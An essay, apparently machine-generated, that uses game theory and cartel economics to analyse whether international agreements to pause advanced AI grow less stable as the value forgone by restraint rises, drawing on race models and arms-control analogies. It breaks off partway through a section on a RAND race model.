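# The rising opportunity cost of AI restraint and the incentive to defect from agreements

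## The argument and the premises it needs

An agreement to pause or slow advanced AI requires each party to keep its AI development or use below the level it could otherwise reach. The opportunity cost of this restraint is the value a party gives up by complying instead of developing freely. Some AI policy writers expect this opportunity cost to rise for as long as an agreement lasts, and each party's incentive to break the agreement to rise with it. If they are right, a pause becomes harder to maintain just as it starts to give safety researchers useful time.

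Suppose that two states agree to stop training models stronger than the ones they already have. When they sign, the next model would be somewhat better at writing software and reading intelligence reports, and neither government thinks that is worth breaking the agreement for. Five years later, chips are faster, researchers have found cheaper ways to train, and companies have rebuilt much of their work around the old models. Either state could now train a model that might do the work of whole research institutes, or break into military networks that the other side cannot defend. The agreement has not changed, but each state could gain far more by breaking it.

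Five years is a realistic length for a pause. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a pause that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a monitored pause between two leading AI powers, finds that each country still has an incentive to advance in secret even though both gain from the pause.

Breaking an agreement's limits is defection, whether a party cheats in secret or withdraws openly. A breakout is a defection that aims at a large lead before the other parties can respond. With those terms the argument needs three premises:

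1. The value that the parties forgo rises while the restraint lasts.
2. A party that defects can capture much of that value.
3. The loss a defector must expect (from punishment, from the end of cooperation, from an AI catastrophe) does not rise as fast.

Therefore agreements grow less stable the longer they last.

People who make the argument nearly always state premise 1 and assume premise 2. They seldom mention premise 3, although the conclusion depends on it most. A tenfold increase in the gain from defecting may not tempt anyone if the expected loss increases twentyfold.

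### The prisoner's dilemma

Most versions of the argument start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Four payoffs describe the game for two states under an AI agreement. The units are arbitrary, and each cell gives the payoff to the party named in the row.

| | The other party complies | The other party races |
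|---|---|---|
| **The party complies** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **The party races** | T = 5 | R = 1 |

If its rival complies, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by complying. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. The temptation is the gain from racing while the rival complies, T minus C, which here is 5 − 3 = 2.

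Played once, with nothing to follow, this game dooms the agreement on the first day, and a temptation of 2 dooms it as surely as a temptation of 20. Rising stakes can therefore matter only where something outside the table was holding the parties back. Call that expected loss L, and say it stands at 3 when the states sign. The temptation is 2, so both comply. Five years on, T has risen to 11 and C is still 3, which makes the temptation 8. If L has crept up to 4, the agreement fails. If L has risen to 12, the agreement is safer than it was at the start, with a margin of 4 where it used to have 1. (The theory of repeated games gives exact conditions for this comparison.)

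If complying parties also share in what AI produces, C might rise to 9 while T rises to 11, and the temptation would again be 2. A boom that raises R, the payoff when everyone races, makes states want an agreement less, but it doesn't make breaking out alone more attractive. Discussions of the "cost of a pause" often conflate these comparisons. Whether a state wants a pause depends on how C compares with R. Whether it keeps to one while its rival complies depends on how T compares with C, and on L.

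### What grows, and at whose expense

Premise 1 covers at least three different things, and they behave differently.

Commercial income goes to companies and their shareholders. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a September 2026 Chinese-language commentary on AI's prisoner's dilemmas, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. It adds that stock markets fell sharply when the two companies' chiefs spoke of slowing down. Companies in that position have a strong reason to resist a pause. But their customers also gain from the products, and sales in one country need not make another country worse off.

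National economic gain is wider and includes higher productivity, new medicines and faster science. Again, one country's growth need not shrink another's, since the other can buy the cheaper goods or copy the methods. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. In this model, a state that loses the race safely may still benefit from spill-overs from the winner's success.

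Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is by definition its rival's loss. If both acquire the same new capability on the same day, both may be stronger, but neither gains an advantage over the other. Heads of government tend to talk about this kind of value. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump, via Reuters, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants development paced so that safeguards can keep up, but Kumari reports that even he holds that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China.

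These categories overlap. A richer state can buy more weapons, and a model that finds faults in a bank's software can find them in a ministry's. The distinction still matters because an agreement can give complying parties a share of income or growth, which raises C along with T, but it cannot give each of two rivals a lead over the other.

It matters for premise 2 as well. A state that cheats in secret cannot sell the forbidden model without revealing that it is cheating, so it cannot get most of the commercial value until it openly withdraws. It can hide military uses and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Growth in AI's commercial value is therefore better evidence that companies will lobby to end a pause than that governments will cheat on one.

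How fast the forgone value grows also depends on what the agreement still allows. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in his own name, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a pausing leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though automated research could have the opposite effect. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents a draft treaty that tries to stop this progress by banning AI research as well as large training runs. If the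 treaty worked, premise 1 would be much weaker for weapons and research. Scher considers the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it looks hard to verify.

### Who makes the argument

People in politics usually make a static version of the argument, that a state has reason to race today, without addressing whether that reason will grow. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". World Journal describes the same trap between the United States and China, and between the leading laboratories.

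The claim about growth over time appears more often on internet forums where people worried about AI risk debate when to pause. Some compare a pause with nuclear arms control. Nobody was selling warheads for profit, they argue, whereas AI writes code and helps to design drugs, so enforcing a pause does economic damage, and does more as AI spreads through the economy. Others conclude that a pause should start early, because far more money will be at stake once AI reaches human level. Both are statements of premise 1. People who reply often address premise 3, arguing that evidence of danger will accumulate too and that fear has sometimes moved governments more than economic loss has, as in the COVID-19 lockdowns. Neither side offers much support for a view on whether the economic damage or the evidence of danger will grow faster.

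*Why I think pause is impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the argument furthest. It begins with the standard account of cooperation among self-interested parties, in which each cooperates because it expects to gain more from continued dealings than from cheating once. The essay argues that this account fails for AI because some level of capability would give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody could punish the holder or catch up. A state could also reach this level undetected, since forbidden research may look just like permitted safety work until the last moment. Once a state has started to cheat, each step brings it closer to the threshold, so "the rational incentive to continue becomes stronger over time", even if the value of reaching the threshold stays the same. Every state knows that its rivals face the same incentive, and grows more suspicious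 that one of them has already started to cheat.

If a breakout can stay secret until it is decisive, punishment and lost cooperation drop out of L, and the essay is right that little remains to hold a party back except the danger of the technology itself. The essay is less convincing about that danger because its model assumes that the winner's prize is positive, as its writer acknowledges in reply to a comment. It applies minimax regret, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Pausing fails under this rule because a party that pauses might lose everything to a secret breakout, while a defector risks only getting caught and losing the status quo. If the defector's possible losses also include extinction, the ranking can reverse.

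### The case against premise 3

The main critics focus on that omission. *The Selfish Moratorium*, published by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI as a plain-language companion to the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, says that people who dismiss a pause usually assume that losing control of a superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. Scher argues that a nuclear warhead gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else.

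In Carlsmith's example, a state that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on its own terms. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the world order that follows is a compromise between what the two states want. A state that defects while its rival complies therefore raises the risk that its own population dies by 40 percentage points.

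Carlsmith leaves the values of these worlds open. If extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own state 1, and a world led by the rival *v*, then a compromise halfway between the two led worlds is worth (1 + *v*)/2. Breaking out is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and complying is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, or 0.45 × (1 + *v*). Complying is worth more whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so a state would break out only if it thought a rival-led world was almost as bad as extinction.

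When C exceeds T, the game is a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to comply if it expects the other to comply and to race if it expects the other to race. The main difficulty is then trust. Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation has this form, and he stresses that a government that does not believe in the danger may race regardless.

Governments act on the losses they perceive, so it matters how those perceptions are changing. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a YouGov poll from the same year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But these figures reflect the views of researchers and the public, while heads of government would make the decision. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven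 acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

The punishment for defecting may also grow as the gains from defecting grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) concludes that if rivals saw American AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States may rise, even if AI could not deliver the shift in power they fear. But a rival has to notice a breakout in time to respond, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* the response window, the time a complying party has to answer a secret advance, shrinks as the pause goes on. Retaliation could therefore become both more severe and less likely, so the expected punishment might rise or fall.

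The most awkward case for the critics is a pause that succeeds. Suppose that five years of safety research cut the extinction risk of a lone breakout from 50% to 20%, while the risk if both keep waiting stays at 10%. In the sum above, breaking out is now worth 0.8, and complying is better only if *v* exceeds about 0.78, so a state must value its rival's world nearly as much as its own. The value of winning has not changed. Safety research has made a breakout less deadly, which is good in itself but also removes part of the danger that deterred both states. A comment beneath *Why I think pause is impossible* anticipates this, arguing that a ban can make cheating undesirable while the cheater would die too, but that the temptation returns as the world gets close to building such systems safely.

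### Why stability matters for the risk of catastrophe

A pause that breaks early still has some value. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. He sees possibly fatal obstacles to a pause of decades, but he expects the early years to be the most valuable for research on making AI safe. A planned five-year pause that broke after three years would still provide three years for that research.

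The way a pause ends could undo some of its gain. A state that breaks the agreement in year four starts with better chips and methods than anyone had when it was signed, so capabilities may jump faster than they would have without a pause. *Why I think pause is impossible* adds the concern that the first to defect are likely to be those least troubled by the danger and most willing to cut corners on safety.

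An agreement can also end sooner because its members expect it to end. A state that expects its rival to leave in year five has a reason to leave in year four, and the rival, expecting that, has a reason to leave in year three. The same reasoning extends back to the negotiations. As Carlsmith observes, governments are less likely to set up a regime they expect to fail.

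## Repeated games: when growing stakes break cooperation and when they support it

A party defects when its temptation exceeds the loss L that it expects to follow. In a repeated game, two parties face the same choice each period and each sees what the other did, so a party that defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. L is the value of that lost cooperation. The temptation and L depend on the same payoffs, so rising stakes can increase both, and the agreement may become weaker, become stronger or stay just as stable.

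The numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates, and are calculated from the payoffs already used for the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1, S = 0). They come from a published model only where the text names one.

### The basic condition

Suppose each state complies until the other defects and then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A period is the time a state needs to notice a defection and respond, say one year. Each state gives less weight to later payoffs. With a discount factor *d* of 0.8, a payoff next year counts 80% as much as the same payoff today, and a payoff in two years counts 64% as much.

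Complying for ever is worth C + *d*C + *d*²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − *d*). Defecting brings T once and R in every later year, which is worth T + *d*R/(1 − *d*). Compliance pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and the inequality simplifies to:

*d* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The minimum *d* for cooperation here is 2/4, or 0.5, so a state that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to defect. The expected loss from defecting is L = *d*(C − R)/(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.8, the loss is 8, four times the temptation of 2.

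A new government might not carry out a threat as severe as racing for ever, but a milder one is enough in this example. If two years of racing were followed by a return to the agreement, the defector would lose 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88, which is still more than it gained.

The condition leaves out the payoff S, but S matters as soon as one state doubts the other. Even when the condition holds, racing forever is also a stable outcome, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. An agreement can therefore fail for lack of trust well before the condition fails. At *d* = 0.8, a state should comply if it sees at least a 14% chance that its rival will. At *d* = 0.55, which barely meets the condition, that chance must be at least 69%.

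The threshold does not depend on the overall size of the stakes, so multiplying all four payoffs by ten leaves it at 0.5. *Country Cartels* (Bernhardt and Rastad, 2014) models two oil-exporting countries that restrict output to keep the price up. In the simplest version of the model, with demand of strength θ, each country earns θ²/8 by keeping to its quota, 9θ²/64 by cheating and θ²/9 when both compete. Putting these into the condition gives a threshold of 9/17, about 0.53, whatever the value of θ, so a cartel in a richer market is no harder to hold together as long as demand stays constant over time.

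### Steady growth

Whether cooperation lasts depends on how the stakes change over time. If all four payoffs grow by a fraction *g* each year, a payoff one year away is multiplied by 1 + *g* for growth and by *d* for discounting, so the condition for cooperation becomes *d*(1 + *g*) ≥ 0.5. (This applies while *d*(1 + *g*) is below 1. At 1 or more, the loss from ending cooperation adds up without limit, so it outweighs any single year's gain.) Growth therefore has the same effect as a higher discount factor. Two states with *d* = 0.45 could not keep an agreement with constant payoffs, but they can if the payoffs grow by 20% a year, because *d*(1 + *g*) is then 0.54.

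With *d* = 0.8 and 10% annual growth, the temptation rises from 2 in the first year to 5.2 ten years later, as people who doubt that a pause can last would expect. L also rises, from 14.7 to 38, so the ratio of L to the temptation stays at 7.3. The agreement is therefore as stable in its eleventh year as in its first, and more stable throughout than it would have been without growth.

Growth also lets an agreement survive slower detection. If the other side takes *n* years to notice a breakout, the defector collects T for *n* years, and the agreement holds only if *d*ⁿ is at least 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, it survives a delay of three years but not four, while with 10% growth it survives a delay of five years.

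According to *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, economists usually think that growing demand helps firms collude, because it makes the short-term gain from cheating small relative to the losses from later retaliation. The article adds that growth may also attract new firms, which makes collusion harder. Vasconcelos (2008) studies the same complication in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*. If *N* firms split a market equally and a cheater can take all of it by undercutting the others, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. An AI agreement between two leading states could similarly become harder to sustain if the rising value of AI gave several more countries a reason to build their own frontier models.

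In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) finds that collusive prices and profits rise with the level of the discount factor and fall with its volatility. If growth in payoffs acts like a higher discount factor, erratic growth probably supports less cooperation than steady growth with the same average, though Dal Bó's model varies the discount factor and not the payoffs.

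### A temporary jump

Growth helps because it makes the future worth more than the present. A sudden jump in today's stakes has the opposite effect. For example, a government might learn of a training method that every rival will probably rediscover within a year, or find itself on the brink of a war in which better models would matter immediately. Breaking out this year is then worth far more than breaking out later. If this year's payoffs are *k* times those of every later year, the temptation is 2*k* while L stays at 8 (with *d* = 0.8), so compliance is worthwhile only if *k* is 4 or less.

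*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) works out this case for firms that collude without a contract. In each period, *N* firms observe the strength of demand and then set their prices simultaneously, and the cheapest seller takes the market. If all charge the monopoly price, each makes a profit of Π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others sells to everyone and makes about *N*Π, a gain of about (*N* − 1)Π. The others respond by selling at cost forever, so the cheater loses all its later profits, which are worth K today. Demand in each period is independent of demand in the last, so K is the same in a boom as in a slump. But the gain from cheating grows with demand, and above some level of demand it exceeds K.

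The cartel survives this by relaxing its terms and lowering the price until each firm's profit is K/(*N* − 1), at which point cheating brings no net gain. The stronger the demand, the further the price has to fall. To outsiders this looks like a price war, although no firm has cheated or is being punished. Price data from real cartels give this prediction only mixed support.

An AI agreement could do something similar by loosening its limits in a year of unusual stakes. Suppose the payoffs jump eightfold for one year, so that the temptation is 16 while L is still 8. Suppose the parties can also choose any degree of restraint between full compliance and an open race, and the temptation shrinks in proportion to the restraint. Halving the restraint lowers the temptation to 8, which no longer exceeds L, so the agreement holds. Each state gets 16 that year, compared with 24 under full compliance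 and 8 in a race.

Agreements that allow only full compliance or none do worse than those that allow partial compliance. Rotemberg and Saloner consider firms that can charge either the monopoly price or the competitive one. The firms know that the monopoly price cannot hold in a boom, so they all compete then, which leaves the cartel less future profit to deter cheating at other times. If the eightfold jump recurs at random, in one year out of ten on average, an agreement that keeps three-quarters of its restraint in jump years has an L of 12, exactly enough to deter a breakout in those years. An agreement that lapses in each jump and resumes afterwards has an L of 7.2 in ordinary years. That still exceeds the ordinary temptation of 2, but it leaves a smaller margin if anything else goes wrong.

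Threats may achieve at most partial restraint in arms. *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium* (Garfinkel 1990) models nations that divide their resources between consumption, peaceful investment and the military. In this model, the threat of punishment in repeated dealings generally does not support disarmament. Military spending can move with the economy, and how it moves depends on whether governments act cooperatively or opportunistically. By analogy, a cap on AI that moves with the stakes might last where a total ban would not.

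The comparison with cartels is imperfect because a cartel can raise its price again after a boom, but states cannot untrain a model or forget how they built it. Each time they loosen the limits, the next breakout starts from a higher level. Rotemberg and Saloner also assume that every firm observes demand before it acts. If only one government knows about a new training method, the other has no reason to propose looser limits, and the first may not want to reveal why it wants them.

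A jump in value tempts a party to defect only if that party can exploit it. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) models firms that choose how much capacity to build before they set prices. Low capacity limits how much a cheating firm can sell, which reduces the temptation to cheat, but it also limits how strongly the other firms can retaliate. Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of capacity. A shortage of AI chips would presumably have both effects too, since it slows down the state that breaks the agreement and also the state that has to catch up.

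Bernhardt and Rastad add a reason why countries may differ from firms. Governments care about what income does for their citizens, and an extra dollar matters more in a bad year. When citizens are sufficiently risk-averse and the country has fixed costs to cover, the incentive to cheat is strongest at very low and very high demand and weakest in between. Both conditions are necessary. If AI agreements behave similarly, a government in a deep recession might cheat because it needs the income more, even though AI has become no more valuable.

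### Growth that stops, and agreements that end

*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models demand as a cycle that firms can foresee, instead of assuming that today's demand is unrelated to tomorrow's. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but collusion is hardest in recessions because firms then have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

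An example with two states whose *d* is 0.6 shows why. In a year when the temptation is 2, L is 3.9 if they expect the payoffs to grow by 10% a year from then on, and 1.8 if they expect them to shrink by 20% a year. They comply in the first case and defect in the second, although the stakes that year are the same. More patient states would keep complying through a steeper decline. At *d* = 0.8, they would defect only if they expected the payoffs to shrink by more than 37.5% a year.

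Parties seldom know where they are in such a cycle. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models demand that switches at random between fast and slow growth. If growth rates are positively correlated over time, so that fast growth now makes fast growth next period more likely, the highest prices that colluding firms can sustain tend to be higher in the fast phase. If the correlation is negative, they tend to be higher in the slow phase. Prices also swing more over the cycle when firms expect short booms and long recessions.

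Beliefs about the trend therefore matter as much to an AI agreement as the trend itself. Governments that expect rapid progress to continue risk losing growing future benefits if they defect. If they instead think the stakes are near their peak, because they expect progress to level off or the advantage of being first to fade, they have reason to defect while the gain is still large.

A fixed end date is the extreme case of a shrinking future. In the agreement's last year there is no future cooperation to lose, so L is 0 and any positive temptation is enough to make a party defect. Because the parties expect this, they also have no future cooperation to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. An uncertain end is much less harmful to cooperation. If the agreement has a chance *h* of collapsing each year for reasons unrelated to cheating, the condition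 for cooperation is *d*(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, the parties can sustain cooperation with a yearly risk of collapse of up to 37.5%.

A five-year pause like the one Plan A proposes need not unravel in this way if something valuable continues after the fifth year and depends on how each party behaved during the pause. This could be a renewed agreement or access to whatever the parties then build together. If both governments expect an open race the day after the pause ends, growth in the value of AI up to that day won't keep them from defecting.

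### A temptation that outgrows the loss

So far the payoffs have grown in proportion. A strict pause may prevent this, because the parties keep using the old models while the value of building new ones rises. Suppose that C and R stay constant, so that L remains 8 at *d* = 0.8, while the temptation grows by 20% a year from 2. It reaches 7.2 by the seventh anniversary and 8.6 by the eighth, when it exceeds L and the agreement that held at signing fails.

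People who doubt long pauses expect this outcome, and the arithmetic supports them. But if both states can foresee what will happen in the eighth year, the agreement unravels backward from that year as it would from a fixed end date, so states with perfect foresight would never sign. The agreement would erode slowly over several years only if the parties misjudged how fast the temptation would grow, or at least thought it might stop growing in time. Many governments would fit that description, but the prediction then depends on their errors and uncertainty as well as on the payoffs.

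A higher payoff from racing can also make cooperation harder to sustain, because a race that benefits everyone more is a weaker punishment for defecting. If AI becomes so useful that R rises from 1 to 2 while T and C stay the same, the temptation is still 2, but L falls from 8 to 4 and the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Cooperation can fall even when the reward for cooperating rises. In a different game, a party gives up 1 to help and the other party receives 3. When both help, each gains 2, and the required discount factor is 1/3. If the helper instead gives up 5 and the other party receives 8, mutual help is worth more to each party, 3 instead of 2, but the required discount factor rises to 5/8 because withholding help now saves 5.

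Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Games*, modeled the evolution of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the payoffs change along with the players' strategies. Cooperation fell sharply because of a trade-off between its benefits and costs. The average payoff could fall even while the potential payoff from mutual cooperation rose. The players inherit strategies and do not plan ahead, so the model is weak evidence about how governments would behave. It does show that a growing joint reward does not guarantee stable cooperation when the cost of restraint grows with it.

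### A decisive win

These examples all assume the game continues after a defection. A decisive advantage would end it, as *Why I think pause is impossible* argues, so that case needs a different calculation.

At *d* = 0.8, complying for ever is worth 3/0.2 = 15 and racing for ever is worth 1/0.2 = 5. Let a breakout succeed with probability *q*. Success is worth W, which includes everything the winner gets afterwards, and failure leads to the race worth 5. (For simplicity, a failed attempt earns nothing extra in its first year.) Breaking out pays when *q*W + (1 − *q*)5 is more than 15, which means when:

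*q* > 10/(W − 5)

If winning is worth 30, a state breaks out once it thinks its chance of success is above 40%, but if winning is worth 55, the threshold falls to 20%. Raising the prize from 30 to 55 would therefore be enough to make a government that puts its chance at 30% defect instead of comply.

Patience no longer helps because the winner's prize also lasts for ever, so a state that cares more about the future gives more weight to both the prize and the agreement. A prize of 30 corresponds to 6 a year at this discount factor. With a prize of 6 a year, the threshold is (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 40% for any *d*.

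Proportional growth doesn't help cooperation either, but it does no harm. If complying, racing and winning all become three times as valuable, the threshold is 30/75, still 40%. A larger prize makes cooperation harder to sustain when it grows faster than the value of complying. With W at 55, raising the value of compliance from 15 to 25 would lift the threshold from 20% back to 40%.

The decision to break out also depends on *q*, the chance that a breakout succeeds. If the response window shrinks as a pause goes on, as it does in the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, *q* rises each year even if the prize stays the same. A state facing a constant prize of 30 might put its chance of success at 25% in the second year and 45% in the sixth, and break out in the sixth. Observers would then wrongly attribute the breakout to a growing opportunity cost rather than to a failure of monitoring.

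### Shifts in power between the parties

So far we have assumed that the two states are identical. In practice one will be ahead, and the lead may change during the agreement. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how such a change can cause a conflict both sides would rather avoid, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

In his model, two parties divide a stream of benefits. Either can use force to lock in an expected share of the stream, but force destroys part of it, so some division always exists that both prefer to fighting. Suppose party 1 is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. It would gladly give party 2 some of the benefits to keep the peace. But party 2 knows that party 1 will later be able to demand better terms, and no court can enforce a promise not to. If the most party 1 can credibly offer is less than party 2 can lock in by force today, party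 2 fights while it still has the advantage.

Let B be the value of the whole stream, and M₁ and M₂ what each party can secure by force. Powell derives this condition for conflict:

*d*M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how fast power is moving towards party 1, and the right side is the surplus that peace preserves. For very patient states in his simplest case, the condition reduces to *p*(1 − *x*) > *x*, where *x* is the share of the value that fighting destroys and *p* is the rise in party 1's chance of winning. If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in that chance is enough to cause one.

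The total value cancels out here too, so the condition would be unchanged if AI made everything at stake ten times more valuable but left the odds alone. The danger arises if a pause changes who is ahead. If a leader stops at the frontier while cheaper training methods let its rival catch up, it may abandon the pause or attack while it still has the advantage, because it has little reason to trust the rival's promise not to exploit its new strength later.

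Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first brings an advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. Similarly, a state that complies with an AI agreement for another year gives its rival another year to break out first. Powell also describes a separate route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. Rising costs of monitoring and defence could push a government towards that choice.

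Whether states fight can depend on how abruptly power shifts. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. A sudden jump in those odds, such as when a strategic mountain pass changes hands, can lead to war. Gradual improvements in AI capabilities resemble the small concessions, while crossing a threshold that confers a decisive advantage resembles gaining the pass.

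In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model of two states and a number of historical cases to argue that an increasing offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. AI advances that favour the attacker may therefore not always make an agreement less stable.

### Which case AI resembles

Commercial AI is closest to steady growth, at least if the agreement lets the parties keep profiting from the systems they have. Selling a forbidden model reveals the cheating, so punishment can follow quickly, and exclusion from a growing market costs more each year. The comparison is less reassuring under a strict freeze, because new uses for old models may keep C rising for a while, but if the gains from the next generation rise faster, the temptation will overtake L even if AI as a whole is booming.

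Military AI is harder to classify because it depends on how long a lead would last. If rivals can copy an advance within a year or two, a breakthrough causes a temporary jump in the stakes, and patient states can keep cooperating through a fairly large one, especially if the agreement can loosen its limits without collapsing. If a state could reach, undetected, a level of capability that gives it a lasting and decisive advantage, the threshold of 10/(W − 5) is the better guide. Growth in W then makes the agreement less stable unless the value of complying keeps up.

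Governments act on their beliefs about which case they are in, even when those beliefs are wrong. A state that wrongly believes in a decisive threshold will act on its own estimates of W and *q*, and a rival that knows this may defect first. A government that expects AI to transform its economy gradually over decades could instead treat the same technical progress as a reason to protect the agreement. I would put more weight on whether governments expect a threshold or gradual change than on any forecast of AI's value, since the same forecast can support either defection or restraint.

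Fear of losing control of the technology also lowers W, so two governments with the same forecast may still choose differently.

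## Models of an AI race: the size of the prize against the risk of catastrophe

In the cases considered so far, a failed breakout leads back to an ordinary race. But a state that builds the decisive system first might lose control of it and suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else, so it has to weigh the prize against the added danger.

### A simple test

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple way to compare the two. Their report concerns AI chips with a built-in security processor, which could prove to outsiders what a chip has computed or block forbidden computations. They ask whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement that relied on such chips. The first bloc to defect restarts the race with a better chance of winning it, but both blocs lose the safety that the agreement gave them. Defection pays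 when:

added chance of winning × value of the prize > added chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that defecting raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 5 points. The state then gains from defecting if the prize is worth more than a quarter (5/20) of the loss from a catastrophe. If it values that loss at 100, it complies when the prize is 20 and defects when the prize is 30. But a state that has grown richer under the agreement also has more to lose. If the loss has risen to 150, the prize must exceed 37.5 to justify defecting, so the state complies again when the prize is 30.

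The terms of an agreement can change these probabilities. If faster detection cut the added chance of winning from 20 percentage points to 10, the prize would have to exceed half the loss for defection to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start, at least if the alternatives reduce the danger equally well.

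Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer chips that only report forbidden computations to chips that block them, although blocking looks safer. If one bloc secretly gets around the restriction on blocking chips, its rival may need a long time to unlock its own chips and catch up. With chips that only report, the rival can respond as soon as it sees the violation. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world in which even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage, which they don't currently find very plausible.

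In the formal version of Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth 0. The agreement is stable if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the first defector's chance of winning, is less than 1. They think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. At those limits, a bloc would defect only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%.

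That result is sensitive to the size of the prize. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and if it is worth more than about 2.2, a bloc would defect even with no head start. A higher risk of catastrophe can offset a larger prize. With a prize of 2 and a one-in-three risk, the threshold returns to 75%.

Aarne and Petrie's condition for a stable agreement implies that the agreement holds whatever the head start once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/V, where V is the value of winning. If V is 4, the risk has to exceed 75%. They give the threshold as 1/V, or 25% in this case, which appears to be a mistake because it would make an agreement easier to keep as the prize grew.

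They acknowledge two simplifications that make agreements look more stable than they would be. A state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI, so the prospect of losing a race should deter it less than the prospect of catastrophe. A defector with a long lead could also use some of that lead to work on safety, which would lower the risk it faced.

### Where the race models began

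Most formal models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several developers compete to build a transformative AI system. Each developer's capability determines how fast it could build the system without precautions, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves a developer's chance of winning, but it also encourages the others to cut theirs, and the winner's system is then more likely to cause a disaster.

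Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. If two equally capable developers race and the winner's system has an 80% chance of being safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.8 without enmity (*e* = 0), because it doesn't mind who wins. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the expected payoff is only 0.4, because a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

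The model in *Racing to the Precipice* fixes the values of winning and of disaster, so it can represent a growing prize only as greater enmity, meaning a wider gap between winning and watching a rival win. Roussel and colleagues also conclude from the model that developers who know too much about each other's progress cut more corners. They object to its assumption that a disaster can never be worse than losing to a hated rival, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that assumption holds.

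### RAND's model: a dilemma or a coordination problem

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a model in which both outcomes are possible. Two countries want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI.

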